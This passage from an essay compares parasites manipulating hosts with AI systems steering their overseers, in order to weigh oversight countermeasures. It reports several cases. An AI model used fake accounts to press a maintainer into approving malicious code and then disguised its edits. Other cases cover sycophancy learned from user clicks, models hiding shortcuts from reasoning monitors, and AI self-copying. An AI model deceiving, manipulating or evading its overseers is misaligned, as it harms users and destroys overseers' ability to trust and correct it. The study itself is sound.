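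A company that trained on these clicks would tend to penalise harm that users notice and reward harm that they don't. We can't tell from the sample how the same users would have rated a more critical reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did compare the two kinds of reply in their trials of sycophantic advice, and participants there also preferred the one that took their side.

Companies don't have to train on raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best reply from samples of increasing size. If the reward model scored disempowering replies higher, their share of the selected replies should have risen with sample size, but it hardly changed in either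 direction. Using that reward model would therefore neither make the problem much worse nor correct it.

The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before that, but the rise took several months, so the release can't be the whole explanation. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise either. Users may have become more willing to talk about personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

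### Fake accounts in a security test

A model can also try to influence an overseer whose approval it needs to finish a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such a case in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. In 122 runs, AISI had asked seven models to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. To measure what the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse.

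In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used fake accounts to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

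Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led it to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, which sometimes occurred without it. The test can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

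The case is better evidence of planning than flattery is, because the model took several steps to get a particular person's approval and changed its approach when challenged. It is less clear whether the model believed that the person was real. AISI (2026) returned to this question in October, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of replaying the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A monitor that trusted the written reasoning could therefore have dismissed a real attack as a harmless exercise.

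## What carries over to AI oversight and what does not

A fluke's genes benefit when it makes killifish easier for birds to catch. It is less obvious what benefits in the same way when an AI system influences the people who judge it. Writers who have compared AI and other technology with parasites disagree about this, and their answers suggest different remedies.

### What spreads and who gains

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas treats the pattern of text behind a chatbot character as the parasite and the character as its symptom. He calls the pattern the replicator, meaning something that is copied with variation and spreads according to its effects. He likens it to a virus, which cannot move or act by itself. He says prions may be a closer match because these misfolded proteins can arise spontaneously and then make other proteins misfold in the same way. He also suggests that patterns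 might spread better if their characters seem to suffer, or really do.

Critics of the essay reply that there is no lineage to study. A language model gets its habits from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights by small amounts to improve its score. Models don't breed, and copying a file of weights introduces almost no errors for selection to act on. A system that can reason could also adopt a parasite's tactics when they suit its goals and drop them when they stop working. One reader objected that companies earn more from popular models and reuse the same methods and data in the next ones. The critics answer that a company has no genome to pass on with small variations.

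In a ScienceAlert article on smartphones, philosopher Rachael Brown and evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argue that some of the most popular apps now serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users. On their account, the companies benefit, while the phone itself gains nothing. In *Smartphones* (2025), a statement from the Australian National University, Brown says that phones often thwart their users' stated goals to achieve the companies' goals. The relationship began as a mutualism, in which both sides gain, but Brown and Brooks argue that it has become parasitic, at least some of the time.

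The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, doubt that it helps to look for a selfish replicator when people do the selecting. Breeders' taste already explains a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, so it adds little to say that the dog's genes manipulate breeders by growing them. They think the idea of a selfish replicator is useful mainly where no intelligent agent is choosing, as when people copy a superstition without thinking.

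These accounts mostly concern different cases, so they conflict less than they seem to. Douglas's account applies where text carries a pattern from one conversation or model to another, which is a reason to filter that text out of training data. If companies gain from the influence, as Brown and Brooks argue, the remedy is to restrict what companies may do. When an evaluator's approval trains a model, the critics' account is the most useful because it focuses on the reward. GPT-4o's flattery also shows that the reward can favor behavior that doesn't serve the company's interest. The flattery probably won clicks, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

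### Whether selection will make AI selfish

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, some variants leave more successors than others, and successors resemble their predecessors. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so he expects competition between companies and between countries to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

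Part of the dispute is about the word "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses it for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI counts as selfish in this sense, whatever its goals. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish to the extent that its own survival is an unconditional goal. Steering an overseer could easily be selfish in the first sense even if the AI has no such goal.

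Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. The conditions don't specify who selects or for what, so meeting them isn't enough reason to expect selfishness. That also requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Market competition needn't have the same result as blind selection. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it.

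They don't claim that domestication makes AI safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Breeders who didn't understand heredity also got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties, and AI developers only partly understand how their models work internally. In the copepod experiment, a small example of the same problem, Hafer-Hahmann selected for resistance to a tapeworm and seems mostly to have changed how active the copepods were.

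In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on what they call evolvable AI. In the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They consider even the breeder scenario risky. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that farmers selected animals for traits that didn't affect people's control over them, while developers select AI for intelligence, which does. They add that manipulation doesn't require superior intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

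Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program wins by checkmate, whatever anyone thinks of its moves. A language model trained on its evaluator's approval gets better at winning that approval. The chess example is therefore a good reply to the claim that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, but a weak one to the worry that training will lead models to steer their overseers.

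Boudry also writes that companies, regulators and consumers push AI systems to be obedient and helpful, even to the point of sycophancy. If so, domesticating AI systems can itself lead them to steer their overseers. Overseers therefore can't take much comfort from showing that these systems aren't selfish. Evaluators who reward agreement can produce a system that flatters them even though it has no goals of its own, much as breeders who selected animals for tameness also got floppy ears.

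The remaining disagreement is about AI systems that "go feral", or reproduce without human control. All these authors think this would be dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. Evolution also requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses lack a source of such variation.

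In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes AI as totally domesticated throughout its history. One reader of his later essay on what AI wants objected that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a serious failure of control, but a system can escape without establishing a population that reproduces. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want measurable criteria for when a system is evolvable enough to need special controls. Without such criteria, one side can call an incident a near miss while the other calls it the start of something worse.

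### Selection without descendants

Much of the evolutionary reasoning about steering works even though a model's answers have no offspring. Suppose two variants of a gene are equally common, and animals with one of them leave 22% more young. In a simple population, the odds of finding that variant rise from 1 to 1.22 in a generation. In the earlier sycophancy calculation, answers that agreed with the user scored 0.2 points higher. With a penalty strength β of 1, training multiplied the odds of agreeing by e^0.2, which is also about 1.22. Both cases follow the same rule:

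new odds = old odds × relative success

A gene's relative success is the ratio of its offspring to its rival's, and an answer's is e^(score difference/β). If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, training multiplies its odds by about 7.4. A gene with 22% more offspring than its rival would need about ten generations to gain as much. Real training only approximates this rule, but the rule explains why models of when manipulation is advantageous can apply to a language model that never reproduces.

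In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a moth with misleading wing patterns is deceptive because the future of its genes depends on fooling predators. A deployed language model has no such stake, he says, so its "deception" only imitates human writing. This is reasonable for a model that nobody trains any further. During training, however, whether a misleading answer fools the evaluator affects whether the model gives more answers like it. Deployment can have the same effect if the company later trains the model on users' clicks.

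Boudry also replies that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving people, so deception should become rarer. That depends on how much of the deception they catch. In Google's accidental experiment, a penalty on written reasoning reduced mentions of shortcuts but increased the use of unmentioned ones. Müller and colleagues similarly warn that imperfect control of feral AI would favour whatever evades it. The same reasoning applies to a company's own training.

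### Comparing the features

| Feature | Parasites | AI systems | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the effect | Genes that change hosts in useful ways leave more copies | Training makes approved answers more likely | Yes, without reproduction |
| Who benefits | The parasite's genes | A higher reward, a company or a text pattern | Poorly |
| Route of influence | Chemicals, hunger, or a cuckoo's eggs and calls | Mostly text | Well for brood parasites, poorly for others |
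| Specificity to susceptible targets | Cuckoos copy the eggs of particular hosts | A model misled the few simulated users who rewarded it | Yes, but the evidence is from simulations |
| Timing | Tapeworms calm a copepod until they are ready to leave it | Harm can build up over a conversation | Unproven |
| Rivalry between manipulators | One parasite can cancel another's effect | Opposing debaters help a judge | Only loosely |
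| Cost of false alarms | Warblers throw out their own eggs | Overseers reject honest work | Yes, but overseers can check again |
| Speed of adaptation | Many generations | A few rounds of training | Poorly |

Brood parasites are the best comparison for how an AI might influence its overseers. Reed warblers fed a lone blackbird chick as much as they would a cuckoo chick when a loudspeaker played a cuckoo's calls, and doctors gave up right answers more often when an AI's sources seemed to support a wrong one. In both cases, a normally informative cue led to a mistake. The comparison works less well for AI systems that can also take actions. Claude Mythos 5, for example, created fake accounts to send persuasive messages to a software maintainer.

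In both parasitism and AI, an average can hide a susceptible group. A cuckoo that specialises in one host can do well even if most birds would reject its egg. Williams and colleagues trained a model that encouraged harmful habits only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so, and standard tests missed the behaviour. Overseers should therefore look at the worst-affected group as well as the average, though they first have to find that group.

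Timing carries over less well. Some parasites protect their host until they are ready to move on, and the equivalent would be a model that behaves well until it has more freedom. Boudry and Friederich discuss the possibility that a selfish model hides its motives during training, but object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their objection is fair against the claim that selection gradually produces selfishness, but a model could also acquire a goal in some other way and then hide it. Caution is also warranted because Jensen and colleagues showed that a hungry parasite can produce well-timed changes without manipulating its host.

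An older roundworm can stop a younger parasite from calming a copepod, but the copepod learns nothing from the conflict. In a debate between AI models, however, one model can point out the other's error to the judge. Developers can also reward one model for exposing another. Two copies of the same model may still make the same mistakes, and the judge would then hear no useful disagreement.

The warblers' problem with false alarms applies almost directly to AI monitors. Suppose a system steers its overseer in 10 of every 10,000 answers, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the honest answers. Only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms will be correct. If the overseer discards every flagged answer, the monitor is worthwhile only if missing a case of steering does at least 11 times as much harm as losing an honest answer. But unlike a warbler, which can't get back an egg it has thrown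 out, an overseer can send flagged answers for a second check.

AI systems and their overseers can adapt faster than parasites and hosts do. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training on user feedback. Developers can replace a model in days, although people's habits of judgement probably change more slowly. We therefore cannot use the tapeworm's apparent lead over the copepod to predict whether AI systems or their overseers will be ahead.

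### Del Giudice's countermeasures in AI oversight

Del Giudice lists four ways hosts might protect their brains: restricting access, making manipulation take more resources, making signals more complex, and increasing robustness. Each has a rough equivalent in AI oversight, but the evidence from AI is stronger for some than for others.

**Limiting channels.** Some bacterial toxins attach to a sugar that is scarce in the brain, even in animals that make plenty of it elsewhere in the body. This scarcity removes a point of entry. Developers could similarly withhold information about who will judge an answer. Williams and colleagues' model used such information to choose its targets, but it needed only some cue that distinguished users, so removing the obvious cues may not be enough. The best evidence is for rewarding models for correctness instead of relying on the evaluator's impressions. When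 Wen and colleagues did this, the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

Limiting a system's channels of influence can go wrong if it also cuts the evaluator off from the facts, as when the reward model for the reading task had no access to the passage. Oversight should give the system fewer ways to influence the judgement while giving the overseer more independent information about the work.

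Overseers can discourage an AI from hiding mistakes by penalizing it when it is caught, but the penalty must grow as the mistakes become harder to notice. Suppose hiding a mistake raises the reward by 0.2 and the evaluator notices one hidden mistake in ten. The penalty must then be at least 2 to cancel the gain. If training makes the mistakes harder to notice, so that the evaluator catches only one in fifty, the penalty must be at least 10. Heavier penalties also do more damage when they are applied to honest answers by mistake. Experiments with this approach have had mixed results. Filters often reduced harmful replies, but the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

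Del Giudice expects hosts to win a contest of resources because they are usually much larger than their parasites. Human overseers may instead be at a disadvantage, because a model can write another convincing paragraph in seconds and a person may need several minutes to check it. Automatic checks and model judges reduce this disadvantage if the model can't learn to exploit them too.

**Diversifying judges and signals.** A parasite finds it harder to imitate a signal that is complex or differs from host to host. For oversight, suppose again that each judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If three judges make mistakes independently and the majority decides, they approve about 97% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. If all three make the same mistakes, the figures stay at 90% and 30%.

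Some evidence suggests that judges have different weaknesses. GPT-4 rarely preferred a needlessly repeated list, while two other models usually did. Debate helped judges by giving them a second source with a reason to disagree. But in the programming experiment, the automatic reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other, which suggests that people share many weaknesses. Rotating judges during training might work as individual egg patterns do, but this is only a conjecture. A model might learn to recognise each judge, or find something that persuades them all.

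Del Giudice warns that separate pathways in the brain often meet at a few shared points, which parasites can attack. Three monitors that all read a model's written reasoning have a similar weakness, because a change in how the model writes could mislead all of them. Tasks with known answers and tests of the finished work would be better additions than a fourth monitor of the same kind.

Detection has worked best where researchers already knew what to look for. DISARM's warnings reduced a harmful adviser's influence on beliefs by 78%, but the tool had access to the adviser's plan. A probe that had identified bad code from models deliberately trained to write it did little better than guessing on code from a model trained with RLHF. Some defenses start before any sign of trouble, as when an animal becomes lethargic at the start of an infection. An overseer could similarly restrict a new model's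 access until it has a good record. This seems sensible, but the comparison with lethargy is conjecture and doesn't show that it works.

### Where the comparison breaks down

**Overseers can inspect, retrain and withdraw a model**, which gives them a strong advantage that host birds lack. A warbler can't look inside a cuckoo or restore an earlier version of it, but OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. Inspection is the least reliable of the three. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. If 10,000 independent tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures a day.

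In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that for thousands of years breeders judged dogs by their behaviour. But a breeder's mistake with one litter affects few people, while a company can give the same model to millions at once. The company may also have trouble withdrawing the model, because it can't recall published weights and users who depend on the model may resist losing it.

**Designers choose the selection pressure.** This also favours the overseer, but only if designers choose well and want what the overseer wants. A host can't decide which worms will reproduce, whereas a developer can reward correctness instead of approval. The developer may still reward something by accident, as with the two simple tests in the programming experiment. In Brown and Brooks's account, a company may also deliberately select for attention at its users' expense. Müller and colleagues argued in their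 original paper that platforms and other later users might also select for virality or evasion of filters. Boudry replies that this is still human choice, like a tobacco company's choice to make cigarettes addictive. He is right that it isn't blind evolution, but that doesn't make the people affected any better off.

**Models can reason about their overseer.** On balance, this favours the model. A virus has to wait for a useful mutation, while Mythos 5 changed its approach after someone publicly challenged its code. A capable model might also work out which answers its evaluators favour and give those answers. The overseer benefits somewhat too, because they can ask a model to explain itself or criticise another model's work. Douglas hopes smarter systems may become less willing to let a harmful pattern use them, but expects this to happen more slowly than the patterns can change.

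**Text recombines freely.** A tapeworm inherits its genes from its parents, but a new prompt can combine parts of many others. Boudry and Friederich argue that so much borrowing between lineages weakens natural selection as an explanation. The borrowing also makes Douglas's prediction of distinct strains less certain, although he guesses that specialised patterns may not mix well. Recombination doesn't clearly favour manipulation or defence, since tricks that work on one model can spread quickly to others, as can warnings and filters.

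**An AI and its overseer can both benefit from their relationship.** A reed warbler gains nothing from a cuckoo's egg and would do best to reject every one, whereas an overseer wants the AI's work and can't simply refuse it. This mutual benefit helps in training, because a model can also earn approval through good work and needn't mislead anyone to score well. It becomes a disadvantage once people depend on the system and find it hard to stop using it.

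Brown and Brooks offer a different biological model for relationships of this kind. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes bite their clients. The clients chase the cheats away or stop visiting. Such policing requires being able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Smartphone users often can't do either, so Brown and Brooks favour collective measures such as restrictions on addictive features. An AI developer is better placed, since it can test a model and withhold it. An ordinary chatbot user is in much the same position as a smartphone user.

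### AI findings by the biologists' standard

Poulin and Maure ask for a controlled infection, evidence that the change benefits the parasite in natural conditions, and a mechanism that connects the two. For AI, the equivalents are a controlled change to training, evidence that the influence raises reward or serves some other stated goal in realistic use, and the internal change that produces the influence. The main findings meet different parts of this standard.

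| Finding | Controlled change to training | Benefit in realistic use | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| More convincing wrong programs | Yes | Partly: more approval, but from ten students | Not found |
| Encouraging harmful habits in susceptible users | Yes | No: the users were simulated | Partly: the model used cues about the user |
| GPT-4o's flattery | No: several changes at once | Probably: users responded well | Not found |
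| Advice that takes the user's side | No: only the replies varied | Partly: participants rated it higher | Not found |
| Chatbot characters that users spread | No | Unclear | Not found |
| Mythos 5's fake accounts | No | No: the maintainer rejected the code | Not found |

The programming result comes closest to meeting the standard. Wen and colleagues could compare a reward for passing simple tests with a reward for being correct, which is much like comparing a virus with and without *egt*. Their evidence is stronger than most laboratory evidence on parasites in one respect, because they knew exactly what the training had rewarded, while biologists usually have to infer what selection favoured. It is weaker in another respect, because a short test with paid students may differ from work at a software company as much as a bottle with a screen differs from a forest.

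Combining results from separate studies is risky here, as it was with the killifish fluke. Cheng, Lee and colleagues showed that people prefer advice that takes their side, which makes it more likely that training on clicks caused GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI could have ruled out the update's other changes by retraining the model without the clicks and keeping everything else the same.

Heil would also count what a parasite loses by manipulating its host. For a model, that means measuring total reward after any penalties for getting caught, not just the approval from one misleading answer. In the programming and user-feedback experiments, training already included whatever penalties the researchers had set, and the behaviour still grew. A company's penalties may be stronger, so the same behaviour might not increase a model's total reward there.

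The mechanism is the largest gap in the evidence, as it is for most parasites. A model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish it, since that reasoning may only justify the answer after the fact. A better test would be to find the internal activity that goes with misleading answers, suppress it, and see whether the model misleads people less while remaining just as accurate. Researchers would then need to restore the activity and check that the misleading answers returned. Hoover, Grove and colleagues ran the equivalent check when they put *egt* back into the virus.
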